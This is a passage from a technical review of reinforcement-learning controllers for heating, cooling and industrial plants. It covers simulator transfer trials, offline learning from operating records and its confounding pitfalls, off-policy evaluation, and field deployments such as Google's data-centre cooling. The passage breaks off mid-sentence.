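Lademann and colleagues describe one such trial, on a heating network in Darmstadt. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler supplies more heat, and a tank stores heat. A second, passive tank sits between the producers and the consumers. The network should supply water at 70°C when the factory is in production and at 55°C when only the building needs heating.

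Every three minutes the policy chose one of three options for each of four devices, giving 81 possible combinations. The two heat and power units and the boiler could be off or run at either of two temperature settings, and the storage tank could charge, discharge or stay idle. Software stopped the policy from switching off a heat and power unit within three hours of starting it. The reward combined the costs of gas, electricity and maintenance with penalties for missed temperatures and frequent starts, which the engineers weighted based on the existing rules.

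The simulator modelled the components and both layers of control logic, and the engineers calibrated it on measurements from the factory. Over a two-day check, its totals were within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the measured gas. However, several calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of the range the engineers had allowed, which suggests that these parameters were compensating for an error elsewhere in the model or in the measurements.

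The team then compared the policy with the rules over 90 simulated days and three real ones:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation from target supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time, as a measure of wear (hours, longer is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
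| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18% and held the temperature slightly better than the rules. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules, and its temperature deviation was three times as large. Emissions were the only measure on which it still did better, by just over 1%.

The test was better controlled than most, because the team reproduced the same heat demand, electricity demand and production schedule for both controllers. However, it could not reproduce the starting temperatures, and over three days the heat already in the tanks can affect the results. Expressing the results per kilowatt-hour reduces this problem but does not remove it. The cost difference of 0.3 cents is therefore weak evidence that the policy is more expensive than the rules. The disappearance of an 18% advantage and the deviation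 of 3.5 K, in a system whose main job is to deliver heat at the right temperature, are harder to attribute to starting temperatures.

The policy behaved similarly in both settings. It kept the storage tank permanently active, switched it often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. The active tank made the network more stable by adding thermal mass, but the policy did not exploit changes in the electricity price, which is the main reason to have a tank and a planning controller. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the lack of forecasts among the policy's inputs, the reward weights, and a discount factor that undervalued later savings, none of which a perfect simulator would have fixed.

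Those flaws explain why the policy was unambitious, but not why it did worse in the factory than in the model. One plausible reason is that the effect of constantly charging and discharging the tank depends on how its layers of hot and cold water mix, which the policy could barely observe. The team also ran MPC and a market-based controller on the same network, and *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides the results of all three. Comparing them could help show how much of the loss comes from RL and how much from relying on any model.

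### Transfers that worked

A much cruder simulator was good enough for an office near Zurich. *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, run by ETH Zurich and the Politecnico di Torino. The policy controlled one valve, which sends cold water through pipes in the ceiling of a 23-square-metre room. Every five minutes it set how far the valve opened, to keep the room between 22 and 24°C during working hours.

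The simulator treated the room as a small circuit in which walls resist the flow of heat and heavy materials store it:

heat capacity × rate of temperature change = heat from outdoors + heat from the next room + heat from the ceiling + a share of the sunshine

Each of the first three terms is a temperature difference divided by a resistance, and a second equation of the same form describes the ceiling. The team fitted four versions of the model to two weeks of data and tested them on another week. The most complex version fitted the first two weeks best, with a typical error of 0.30°C, but a simpler one had a smaller error on the new week, 0.59°C against 0.62°C. None reproduced the late-afternoon temperature peaks, which probably came from unmeasured heat sources such as lights and appliances.

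The policy trained on 30 repetitions of a simulated summer. In simulation, it used 15% less energy than the best hand-written rules and reduced temperature violations by at least 20%. In the real office, in July and August 2023, it reduced violations by 68% and used about the same energy as the rules. By this comparison, the simulator overestimated the energy saving and underestimated the gain in comfort, but the policy was still useful.

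The 68% figure needs some caution because the rules ran for only six days, at the end of June, so the team had to adjust for weather. It scaled each day's violations according to outdoor temperature and sunshine, so a day with half the average sunshine had its violations doubled. The team also dropped every day on which the controller lost its connection for 2.5 hours or more. The policy probably controlled the temperature better than the rules, but six days are too few to be confident about how much better.

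The Madrid house was a harder control problem. Manjavacas and colleagues' policy set the heat pump's water temperature and the valves for seven zones every half hour. From 24 March to 5 April 2026, it kept the rooms within the residents' chosen limits, apart from brief peaks of less than 1°C in a bathroom and dressing area. The water temperature stayed close to 34°C, without the abrupt changes that can wear out a heat pump.

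The team had no baseline in the real house because the floor holds heat for so long that swapping controllers would have mixed up their effects. The trial therefore showed that the policy could run the system, but not that it saved energy. The trial also did not cover the coldest months, when the policy had let one bedroom fall up to 2°C below its lower limit in simulation.

The best comparison comes from a Berkeley facility with identical test cells side by side, each with solar panels and a battery. In the summer of 2020, Touzani and colleagues ran the policy in one cell and hand-written rules in the other, under the same weather. With a constant electricity price, the policy reduced costs by 0.6% and let the room overheat more than the rules did. It saved 29.4% when the price was ten times higher in the evening, and 39.6% when there were three price levels.

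Much of the gain in the evening-price experiment came from the battery, which the policy discharged further than the rule-based baseline did while power was expensive. Part of the gain may also reflect a badly configured baseline, because a preheating mode in its equipment overrode the chosen settings and heated the cell on several cool summer mornings.

During working hours, the later Berkeley policy had only four actions, which combined a fully open or minimum setting for the outdoor-air damper with chilled water at 6.7 or 10°C. Guo and colleagues ran it for nine days and the rules for 22 days between August and October 2023. On mild days the policy saved 16.8% after a correction for outdoor temperature, mostly by opening the damper to let cool air in, whereas the rules kept it at its minimum all day. A competent engineer could have written a rule to open the damper in mild weather, so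 this saving shows that the transfer worked but is little evidence of the value of learning. On hot days the policy had almost no advantage, even excluding the afternoon when the safety routine had to intervene.

### Why did Darmstadt come out worse?

Model accuracy doesn't explain how well the policies transferred. The Darmstadt simulator was within 5–6% on energy, the Zurich model was off by more than half a degree, and the first Berkeley model predicted indoor temperature to within about 2% but did not capture the air handler's unwanted heating. These errors are in different units, but nobody could have used any of them to predict which policy would transfer well.

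How easily the plant recovers from mistakes may be a better explanation. The Zurich policy saw the room temperature every five minutes and could correct most mistakes with one valve. When somebody opened the door to a cooler room on 16 August, the temperature fell sharply and the policy shut the valve, although its simulator contained no doors. In Darmstadt, the policy had to coordinate four devices, some of which must run for hours, around tanks whose contents it could not observe well. This fits the lemma, which predicts more trouble when the effects of mistakes last longer. But ease of recovery doesn't explain every result. Underfloor heating in Madrid is also slow, and that policy stayed within its limits, though the weather was mild and little heating was needed.

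The size and source of the available gain probably also matter. Discharging a battery when the price is ten times normal, or using cold outdoor air, beats the alternative by a wide margin, so a simulator can be quite wrong and still rank those options correctly. The Darmstadt policy's simulated advantage came from how several machines interact, which leaves more places where an error could go unnoticed.

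Part of the contrast also comes from how the trials measured performance. The Darmstadt trial compared its policy with working rules under matched demand. The Madrid trial had no baseline, the Zurich trial had a six-day baseline, and both Berkeley baselines had obvious weaknesses. The Darmstadt policy ran the network stably for three days, which would have counted as a success by the Madrid trial's standard. The five trials differ in almost everything, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from the plants and how much from the tests.

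Transfer has also succeeded on systems larger than a small room. A policy trained in a simulator runs a distillation column at a chemical plant of the Japanese company ENEOS.

### Ways to narrow the gap

The most direct approach is calibration, in which engineers adjust the simulator's parameters until its output matches measurements from the real system. Touzani and colleagues' simulator initially had an error of 10.9% in indoor temperature for the cell that the RL policy would control. Adjusting the simulated insulation cut the error to 6.3%, adjusting air leakage as well cut it to 2.9%, and adding the heat stored in furniture and other contents cut it to 2.1%.

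That is a large improvement for three parameters, but calibration can only adjust what the model already contains, under the conditions covered by the measurements. Changing the insulation value could not have revealed the missing control sequence, and the team concluded that its calibration data had not covered the situations that came up in the tests. Calibration also takes more than one round. After the first attempts on the real system, the Berkeley team corrected its model of the supply fan and retrained the policy. It could not model the battery's erratic charging well, so it left that error in.

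The alternative is to accept that the model is wrong and train on many versions of it. This is domain randomisation: the engineer varies uncertain quantities such as insulation, sensor noise or weather from one training run to the next, and looks for the policy with the highest

average over plausible models of (value of the policy in that model)

A policy trained on several different models tends to give up some performance in exchange for safety. Suppose one strategy saves 10% if a building's walls are well insulated and loses 10% if they are not, while another saves 3% either way. If both kinds of wall are equally likely, training only on a well-insulated model selects the first strategy, and training on both models selects the second.

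Manjavacas and colleagues randomised the weather and the residents' temperature settings during training, but not the building. They tested a policy for a simpler simulated house on versions with worse windows, leakier walls and aged materials. Temperature violations averaged around 0.1°C in most cases and about 0.5°C in the worst, but energy use rose in every case. This supports the idea that a policy can tolerate a somewhat different building, but the evidence is limited because the tests were simulated and included no policy trained without randomisation.

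Randomisation also covers only the errors that the designers thought to vary. When the Madrid team found that real humidity and sunshine differed from its weather file, it adjusted the mean and spread of the simulated values to match, and the policy performed better in the house. This was closer to calibration than to blind variation. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic-signal control, compares the two approaches more systematically. It introduces errors separately into what the controller observes, what its actions do, how traffic responds and how the reward works. Methods that estimated the specific error and corrected it generally recovered lost performance more consistently than those based mainly on randomisation. The size of the gap was a poor predictor of how well any remedy would work.

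An engineer can also fine-tune the policy on the real system after training it in the simulator. This could correct errors that nobody anticipated, and some algorithms can mix stored simulated experience with new measurements, so the policy does not have to relearn everything. None of the five trials did this. Manjavacas and colleagues propose retraining their policy later on data from the house. In the middle of the Zurich trial, the building's operators lowered the cooling water from 19 to 18°C, and the available cooling power rose from about 600 to 750 watts. The Zurich team responded by training a new policy in the simulator and installing it.

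Starting in a simulator is appealing because learning directly on a real system can take too many steps. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a rig in which a policy plays video games by watching a screen through a camera and sending real keystrokes. A policy trained in simulation failed badly on the rig, even though the games were the same. A policy that learned directly on the rig reached about 49% of human performance after 10 million steps. A building controller that acts every five minutes would need 95 years to take that many steps.

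Fine-tuning should need far fewer steps than training from scratch, but how many fewer is unknown for buildings and factories. Ali and colleagues have dropped the simulator, and their hotel controller, still in shadow mode, learns every night from the building's data. Another option is to replace the hand-built simulator with a surrogate model learned from operating records. This avoids much of the modelling work, but the surrogate has no data on anything the old controller never tried.

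## Can a controller learn from operating records alone?

Most large plants already store years of sensor readings and commands. A controller that could learn from these records would need neither a simulator nor experiments on running equipment. But the existing controller chose every recorded action in response to the conditions at the time. If it opens a cooling valve whenever a room heats up, the records will show open valves and warming rooms together, and the valve's own effect will be hard to isolate.

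### How a cooling valve can seem to heat a room

Suppose that a room's temperature changes at every step according to

temperature change = 0.5 × heat load − 0.04 × valve opening

The incumbent always sets the valve opening to 10 times the heat load. When the load is 4, the valve opens to 40 and the room warms by 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 degrees. When the load is 8, the valve opens to 80 and the room warms by 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8 degrees. An engineer who plots warming against valve opening gets a perfect straight line that rises by 0.01 degrees per unit. Opening the valve therefore appears to heat the room, and a controller built on this evidence would close the valve to cool it.

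Recording the load as well does not help. Let a be the estimated effect of the load and b the estimated effect of the valve. Because the valve opening is always 10 times the load, every pair of values with a + 10b = 0.1 fits the records exactly. The true pair (a = 0.5, b = −0.04) fits, but so do the pairs for a valve that does nothing (a = 0.1, b = 0) and a valve that heats the room (a = 0, b = 0.01). Collecting more records of the same kind would not show which pair is correct.

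Small random moves of the valve would. At a load of 8, let the valve go to 75 or 85 at random instead of 80. The room then warms by 1.0 degrees at 75 and by 0.6 at 85, so ten extra units of opening cool it by 0.4 degrees, or 0.04 per unit. If the engineer records the random part of each move, the method works even when nobody measures the load, because a coin flip has nothing to do with the load. The precision is roughly

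error in the estimated effect = scatter in the temperature change ÷ (size of the moves × √number of readings)

With a scatter of 0.2 degrees, moves of 5 units and 100 readings, the error is 0.004, a tenth of the true effect. Collecting those readings at one every five minutes takes a little over eight hours. A real room responds with a delay, so each move has to last longer, but the advantage over passive records is still very large.

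Both wrong answers occur in practice. Luo and colleagues trained a network on records from the old rules, and its predictions ignored the controller's actions, so it had in effect learned that the valve does nothing. *ThermoForce* (2026), a paper on a model for building control, warns of the same outcome and proposes a two-stage remedy. The first stage uses periods when the equipment is off to learn how the room behaves on its own. The second holds those learned values fixed and estimates the equipment's effect from what the first stage leaves unexplained, accepting only estimates with the physically possible sign.

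In the example, periods with heat in the room and the valve shut would give the 0.5, and the −0.04 would follow from it. But this incumbent shuts the valve only when there is no load, so its records contain no such periods. *ThermoForce* also uses one to three days of deliberate probing, a small experiment of the kind that learning from records was supposed to avoid. The probing compares pairs of runs with the same weather and occupancy but different control.

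### Why the gaps in the records attract the learner

Even when the records contain some variation, they never cover every action. Offline RL usually works by estimating an action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. A common method repeatedly moves each estimate toward

r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that followed and γ is the discount factor.

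Updating toward the highest estimated value causes trouble when the records cover only some of the possible actions. Suppose they contain only valve openings between 30% and 50%. A neural network will still produce a value for 100%, by extrapolation, and that value may be far too high or far too low. Taking the maximum selects the estimates that are too high. The update then copies the error into the value of the previous state, and later updates copy it into the states before that. If the maximum is too high by e at every step, the errors add up to γe ÷ (1 − γ), which is 49 times e when the discount factor γ is 0.98.

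A controller that learns live would eventually open the valve fully, receive a lower reward than it predicted and correct its estimate. An offline learner never gets that feedback. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) uses the standard term for this problem, distribution shift, which means that the new policy reaches combinations of state and action that the records barely cover.

### Four remedies

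The simplest remedy keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose the policy π that maximises, on average over the records,

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action in the records. If the estimated value rises by k for every unit of change in the action, the best departure from the record is λk ÷ 2, so doubling λ doubles how far the policy moves. The team scaled λ by the typical size of Q, so that it would not depend on the units of the reward, and this strength was the only setting it tuned.

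A policy that stays close to a mediocre incumbent will usually be mediocre too, though it can do better than any single day in the records. If one operator started a process well and another finished it well, the learner can combine the two halves. *HOFLON* (2025), a method for starting up industrial processes and switching them between product grades, aims to do this. It learns one function that estimates the value of an action and another that estimates how typical the action is of past operation. While the process runs, it searches for an action that scores well on both and does not change the settings too abruptly.

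Pessimism is another remedy. The learner lowers the value of an action in proportion to how uncertain the estimate is, for example by training several networks and using

pessimistic value = average estimate − κ × spread of the estimates

where κ sets the degree of caution. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, applied the same idea to a simulator learned from the records of coal-fired power stations. Their method handles each simulated step as follows.

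1. It adds small random disturbances to the simulator's input. If the predictions vary too much, it discards the step.
2. A second network estimates p, a measure of how common that combination of state and action is in the records.
3. If p is below a threshold l, the method reduces the reward to reward ÷ (1 + κ × (l − p)).

With κ = 5, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The formula works only when rewards are positive, as DeepThermal's always are, because dividing a negative reward would make the unfamiliar action look better.

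Too much pessimism can make a controller abandon a good policy if it later continues learning live. Suppose it values its policy at 10 when the true value is 50. If it then tries a new action and earns 30, the action looks like an improvement, and the controller switches to a worse policy. Calibration prevents this by using the discounted sum of rewards that the incumbent actually earned as a floor for the estimates.

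Ali and colleagues used this for their hotel controller. Gaps in the records cut the sum short, so they assumed the worst possible value for everything after a gap. In the part of training that fits values directly to these sums, they also used only records with at least 194 further steps, about 16 hours. With γ = 0.98, everything after that has a weight of only 0.98¹⁹⁴, or about 2%.

The remaining remedy is to build physical constraints into the model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimated possible savings from records of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling. Its model could only respond in physically sensible directions, and the paper also checked that the hypothetical settings stayed within the range of the training data. DeepThermal's simulator follows the order of the process, from the coal mills to the burner to the steam. The data-centre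 model of Zhan and colleagues links each temperature sensor to the cooling units near it.

That model also predicts each step twice, once forward and once backward, and training penalises any failure of the two to cancel:

(predicted forward change + predicted backward change)²

This term, which the team calls time-reversal symmetry, is probably better described as a consistency check between two models. The team presents it as a basic law of physics, but warm and cold air do not unmix once mixed. On the team's small test rig, the policy trained with the term saved more energy than the one trained without it.

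None of these remedies fully solves the valve problem. A rule that cooling valves cannot heat rooms eliminates the worst answer, but a valve with no effect still fits the records, and so does a valve more than twice as strong as the real one (a = 1.0 and b = −0.09). Staying near the recorded actions limits the damage from choosing the wrong answer.

Records of human operators may be more useful than records of fixed rules, because people do different things in similar conditions. But operators also respond to things that sensors don't capture, such as the sound of a pump or a call from the next shift. This brings the confounding back in a form that is harder to detect.

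### Grading a policy that has never run

Before anyone installs a policy learned from records, off-policy evaluation tries to estimate how well the policy would perform, using data that a different controller produced.

One approach reweights the records. Each recorded day gets the weight

product over all steps of (chance that the new policy takes the recorded action ÷ chance that the incumbent took it)

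and the weighted average of the returns estimates the new policy's value. This works well for short problems in which the old policy acted partly at random. Hand-written rules do not act at random, so if the new policy is also deterministic, a day gets a weight of zero as soon as the two disagree once. The only days that count are those on which they agreed throughout, and these contain no evidence about what a disagreement would achieve.

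Days when a new controller would have matched every recorded decision are rare. If it has a 90% chance of matching each decision, independently of the others, it matches 100 in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, about one in 38,000. At one decision every five minutes, 100 decisions take roughly a working day, so an engineer would wait about a century for one usable day.

Fitted Q evaluation avoids this by learning the new policy's value with the update

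Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

The evaluation uses the new policy's next action instead of the maximum, which removes one source of optimism. However, that action may be missing from the records, so the evaluation relies on the same kind of extrapolation as the learning did. An error that makes a policy look good during training can easily make it look good during evaluation too.

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation underexplored in the process industries, although trying untested policies there is expensive and records are plentiful. Ali and colleagues use fitted Q evaluation only as a hint about direction and add simpler checks. They measure how far the policy's valve positions are from the incumbent controller's and check whether the policy's value estimates match the returns that followed. If the average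 error in those estimates exceeds 5, they ignore the policy's value scores.

The last check counts how often the policy moves the valve in the physically right direction when it differs from the incumbent by at least five percentage points. A policy can pass by opening valves in warm rooms and still open them much too far. These checks can reject a bad policy, but they can't show that a policy that passes would save energy.

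### Two hotels and a discarded simulator

The hotel project gives the most candid account of what goes wrong when a controller learns from records. In two hotels, a small on-site computer takes readings every five minutes and calculates how far each chilled-water valve should open. The team had no physics-based simulator and no permission to explore, so it first built a surrogate model from building records. To predict what a unit would do next, the surrogate found the seven most similar moments in that unit's history and combined the changes that followed.

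The surrogate reproduced the confounding in the records almost perfectly. For some units, it had learned that hot rooms go with open valves, and for most, that the valve did nothing. Valve opening and energy use rose together in the raw records but moved in opposite directions in the surrogate on 26 of the 45 units tested. In one training run, the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps because the surrogate did not respond to the policy's actions. In another, the value estimates reached −34,000, though realised returns in a later experiment were around −30.

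The team added physical rules for each unit to the surrogate, including a constraint on the sign of the valve's effect on energy, which cut the error in six-hour energy predictions about sixfold. It also had to change the reward, because a bonus for low energy use would have led the policy to shut the valve and let the room overheat. Eventually a policy passed the tests the team had set in advance. In the surrogate, rather than in the hotel itself, one unit's share of time outside the comfort limits fell from 57.4% to 42.3%, and its energy use fell to 90.2% of its historical level.

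Ali and colleagues then stopped using the surrogate simulator. A policy trained from scratch in it drifted into conditions the records did not cover, and every fix that worked brought the policy back within the records, where a simulator adds little. They also could not use the surrogate to tell whether a policy would outperform the controller already in use. Each site needed its own patches and training campaign, and the resulting policy did not change after training.

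The second version learns directly from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the command that the equipment carried out, the reward and the next state. At two o'clock every morning it makes up to 10,000 updates, using the latest day's data and older records, which takes about 45 minutes. The software tests the new policy on Sundays that it kept out of the training data. If the policy passes, it replaces the old one without a restart. A penalty keeps it near a reference action:

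β × ((policy's valve position − reference position) ÷ 10 percentage points)²

A departure of 20 points therefore costs four times as much as one of 10.

Such terms proved necessary in a replay of sixty days of records. Without them, the policy's valve positions drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the incumbent's. In another run, the value estimates had reached only −2 after 55,000 updates, although realised returns were around −30.

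A recorded transition correctly shows what followed an action, but not how much of the result was due to that action, so Ali and colleagues overstate when they call transitions "the one teacher always correct about causality". In shadow mode, the incumbent still chooses every command, so each night adds more of the kind of data that misled the surrogate. The second, live version no longer uses the surrogate, but it still starts from what the first policy learned there, because that policy supplies its reference actions.

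Since 19 September 2026, the frozen first policy has run in shadow mode on 104 units at one of the hotels. It generally recommends more cooling in warmer rooms, with a correlation of 0.55. On fan-coil units, the small units that cool individual rooms, its output tends to jump between fully open and fully shut. Some of these units were not included in its training. The shadow run also revealed that the fans in these units were off 23% of the time, although the records showed them as always on. Nobody could calculate the energy effect because a meter was broken.

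The nightly learner has also run only in shadow mode, and the team has set targets for its first four weeks but not yet reported results. Ali and colleagues say they have not established how it affects energy use or comfort, but they claim to have shown that it is fit to take control. They plan a pilot on alternate days to test whether it performs better than the existing controller.

### DeepThermal gives advice

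DeepThermal ran in advisory mode in its tests, with human operators making the adjustments, although it is often cited as an early example of offline RL controlling heavy industry. Its developers describe it as deployed in four coal-fired power stations in China. During the tests, a control-room screen showed the recommended value of each setting below the current one, in red if the difference was large and yellow if it was moderate.

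The system learned from one to two years of records, which covered more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. Engineers condensed the control variables into 30 to 50 actions. The reward gave 80% of the weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to reducing nitrogen oxides. Modern units already burn coal at 90–94% efficiency, but Zhan and colleagues calculate that another half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

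The six reported tests, at two of the stations, each lasted between about one and two hours. Peak efficiency in each test was 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above the starting value. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%.

These were before-and-after tests without a control period, and using the highest reading in each test tends to overstate the improvement. If efficiency only fluctuated at random, the highest of ten independent readings would beat the first one nine times out of ten. Other signs of better combustion make chance a less likely explanation. In the best test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1°C, and in another, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. The operators may well have improved combustion with the system's help, but an hour or two of attentive operation is weak evidence of how much efficiency would improve over a year.

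### A heating laboratory in Denmark

A Danish test put a policy trained from operating records in closed-loop control, though in a very small system. *Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Heating Ventilation and Air-conditioning* (Blad, 2022) describes two unoccupied buildings of 9 and 16 square metres with underfloor heating. Conventional rules controlled the heating for 85 days, and a neural network with a memory of past readings was trained on those records to simulate the buildings. The policy was trained in this simulation and then controlled the water temperature and valves from 7 January to 10 March 2022.

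This is the approach that the hotel team gave up on. Blad, Bøgh and Kallesøe (2022), in *Data-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning for HVAC-Systems*, preferred a learned model to training directly on the records because it could generate situations that the records lacked. The Danish system was much simpler, and its records had a useful accident in them. The incumbent used one rule for the water temperature in spring and another in winter:

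spring: water temperature = 45 − 0.6 × outdoor temperature

winter: water temperature = 38 − 0.6 × outdoor temperature

The records therefore included water temperatures seven degrees apart at the same outdoor temperature. The change coincided with the season, so it was a poor experiment, but it provided more variation than a single fixed rule would have.

When the sun was not overheating the buildings, the spread of room temperatures was 43% smaller in one building and 63% smaller in the other than under the old rules. The policy also seemed to let the rooms cool slightly before the sun came in, as a planning controller should.

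The saving is much less certain. The weather differed between the two periods, so Blad could not compare energy use directly. The policy used cooler water and kept the valves open about 65% of the time instead of 42%. Heat pumps run more efficiently that way, so he inferred a saving of at least 10%. Blad, Bøgh and colleagues (2023), in *A Laboratory Test of an Offline-trained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, raised the figure to at least 14%. But the laboratory had an electric water heater instead of a heat pump, so the saving was calculated rather than measured.

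The test did not rely on records alone, because the policy also chose exploratory actions 3% of the time. Conventional rules were ready to take over if a room left its limits. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes two process-industry controllers, one for a distillation column and one for a set of open ponds for growing algae, that trained on records first and then continued learning on the live process.

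### A data centre under closed-loop control

The strongest evidence comes from the data-centre project, led by the same researcher as DeepThermal. It took place in a commercial data centre in China, in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units supplied with chilled water. The policy set each unit's fan speed and valve opening every five minutes, and the software sent its commands directly to the equipment.

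The training data covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000). The reward penalized the cube of each fan's speed, valve opening, and air temperatures near or above their limits. Speed was cubed because a fan's power varies with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power by about 27%. To avoid abrupt changes, the software averaged each command with the previous four.

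The data centre's operator first let the policy control four units in each room, then six, then all of them. The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded its 25°C limit. Zhan and colleagues measured efficiency as the energy used by the cooling units divided by the energy used by the servers. Compared with the conventional controllers, the policy lowered this ratio by 14–18% when it controlled four units, 16% when it controlled six, and 20–21% when it controlled all of them.

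The baseline for these percentages is small, with only about fourteen hours of conventional control in each room, over two days in May that the team selected for similar server loads. The tests with all units took place in late October and November. The difference in season probably does not explain the result, because a server room depends less on the weather than an office does, and the ratio also fell when the policy took over from the conventional controllers in the autumn. The team also ran four units in one room under the policy for two weeks and then under conventional control for two more. The policy had the lower ratio at every level of server load.

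The saving is also small in absolute terms, because the cooling units use little energy compared with the servers. In the first room, the cooling units' energy use fell from 4.32% to 3.40% of the servers', a saving equal to a little under 1% of the servers' electricity. The policy did this mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly, which could shift work to the chillers elsewhere in the building. The team found that the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the incoming water stayed steady, which is reassuring but doesn't measure the chillers' energy use.

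Part of the gain may be due to weak conventional controllers, which kept several fans at nearly constant speed while the server load changed. An engineer could have written a rule to adjust those fans. To compare methods more directly, the team built a rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit and tested each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Conservative Q-learning, a standard pessimistic method, kept energy use low but repeatedly let the air get too warm. It penalizes actions that are rare in the records, which are not necessarily the ones that overheat a server.

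The data-centre policy was frozen while it ran, but the design allows retraining every few months on new data. That data will include the policy's own choices as well as the old controllers', so the next version can learn from what happened when a fan slowed down under load.

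## What happens when a controller experiments on a running cooling plant?

A controller that acts every five minutes collects 288 samples a day, so a million steps take about nine and a half years. Reinforcement learning methods that start with no prior knowledge can need more. *Gnu-RL* (Chen, Cai and Bergés, 2020) cites a controller that needed five million steps in simulation, or 47.5 years of building time, to match an ordinary feedback controller. Another started by imitating an existing controller and then still needed a year of simulated operation to perform about as well.

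No building owner will wait that long, so teams that learn on running equipment have to learn from less data. They start from old records, use a model with few parameters, or pool data from many similar machines. Sampling more often helps only if the plant responds quickly, because readings taken ten seconds apart from a slow-responding tank are nearly identical.

Some of the RL teams reviewed by Khabbazi and colleagues did not train in a simulator first, although the review says they all did. The engineers in the Google and Trane trials had no simulator of their plants, and Chen and colleagues tested their controller in a conference room without building one. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier case from 2016, in which a controller with only two actions, on and off, learned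 from 15 days of running the equipment in a test room in Leuven, Belgium.

### Google's data centres, from advice to control

Google's data centres are probably the best-known case of machine learning applied to cooling. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the first version, which ran in advisory mode. A group of neural networks learned from old sensor records to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE):

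PUE = energy used by the whole building ÷ energy used by the computing equipment

Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break a limit. In a live test, PUE fell when engineers turned the recommendations on and rose again when they turned them off. Google reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. Switching the system on and off is a sensible test, but the published graph covers only one day at one site. In 2020, Chen and colleagues still knew of no technical publication on the result.

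The 15% figure is a reduction in overhead, the energy used by everything except the computers. Suppose a site's computers use 100 units of energy and its overhead is 12, for a PUE of 1.12. Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 1.8 units, which lowers the PUE to about 1.10 and total electricity use by 1.6%. Data Centre Magazine (2026) credited the system with a 15% improvement in overall PUE. At this site, that would mean a PUE of 0.95, which is impossible because the whole building would use less energy than the computers inside it.

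Google's operators said the system had taught them useful practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines instead of fewer. But they also complained that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore moved to closed-loop control, which Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe. Every five minutes, software in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions on energy use, and sent the best permitted ones to the plant. It had eight safeguards:

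1. The software estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence.
2. It checked the chosen actions against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked them again against its own.
3. The cloud software and the plant stayed in constant communication.
4. Software continuously monitored whether the controller was breaking any limits.
5. If it did, the plant automatically switched to a neutral state.
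6. The switch was smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.
7. The old rules remained available as a backup.
8. Operators could override the controller at any time.

Google also limited the controller to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the plant fell back to its old rules, a figure that would help anyone copying the design.

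When direct control began, the plants used 12% less energy per ton of cooling than they had historically. Nine months later, the saving was about 30%. Google attributes the increase to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. But other changes over those months could have contributed, and the comparison was with past performance rather than with the old rules running on alternate days. One operator was impressed that the controller used winter conditions to make colder water than usual, but that gain depends on the season as well as on learning. The graph also shows a trailing twelve-month average. If that average included months before the launch, it would have risen even if the saving had been constant from the first day.

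An ordinary building can't collect as much data as Google used. A single plant sampled every five minutes would take more than 600 years to produce 68 million examples, so Google must have pooled data from many sites or machines, or sampled much more often.

Luo and colleagues, who based the controller in the Google and Trane trials on a similar algorithm, give the most informative later description of the system. They say that cooling demand in a Google data centre is relatively stable, and that the earlier system did not choose how many chillers and pumps to run. Google did not call the earlier system reinforcement learning in either of its two announcements.

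### Three hours of random settings

Another Google team experimented on a different part of the cooling system, the units that blow cold air through a server floor. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a floor with dozens of these units, each with a fan and a cold-water valve. The existing controllers adjusted each unit separately, so some units could run at full capacity while others did little. Supervisory rules then had to rebalance them.

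The team started with a model that predicted no change at all, then moved every fan and valve at random for three hours. Every 30 seconds, each setting changed according to

new setting = old setting + random step between −Δ and +Δ

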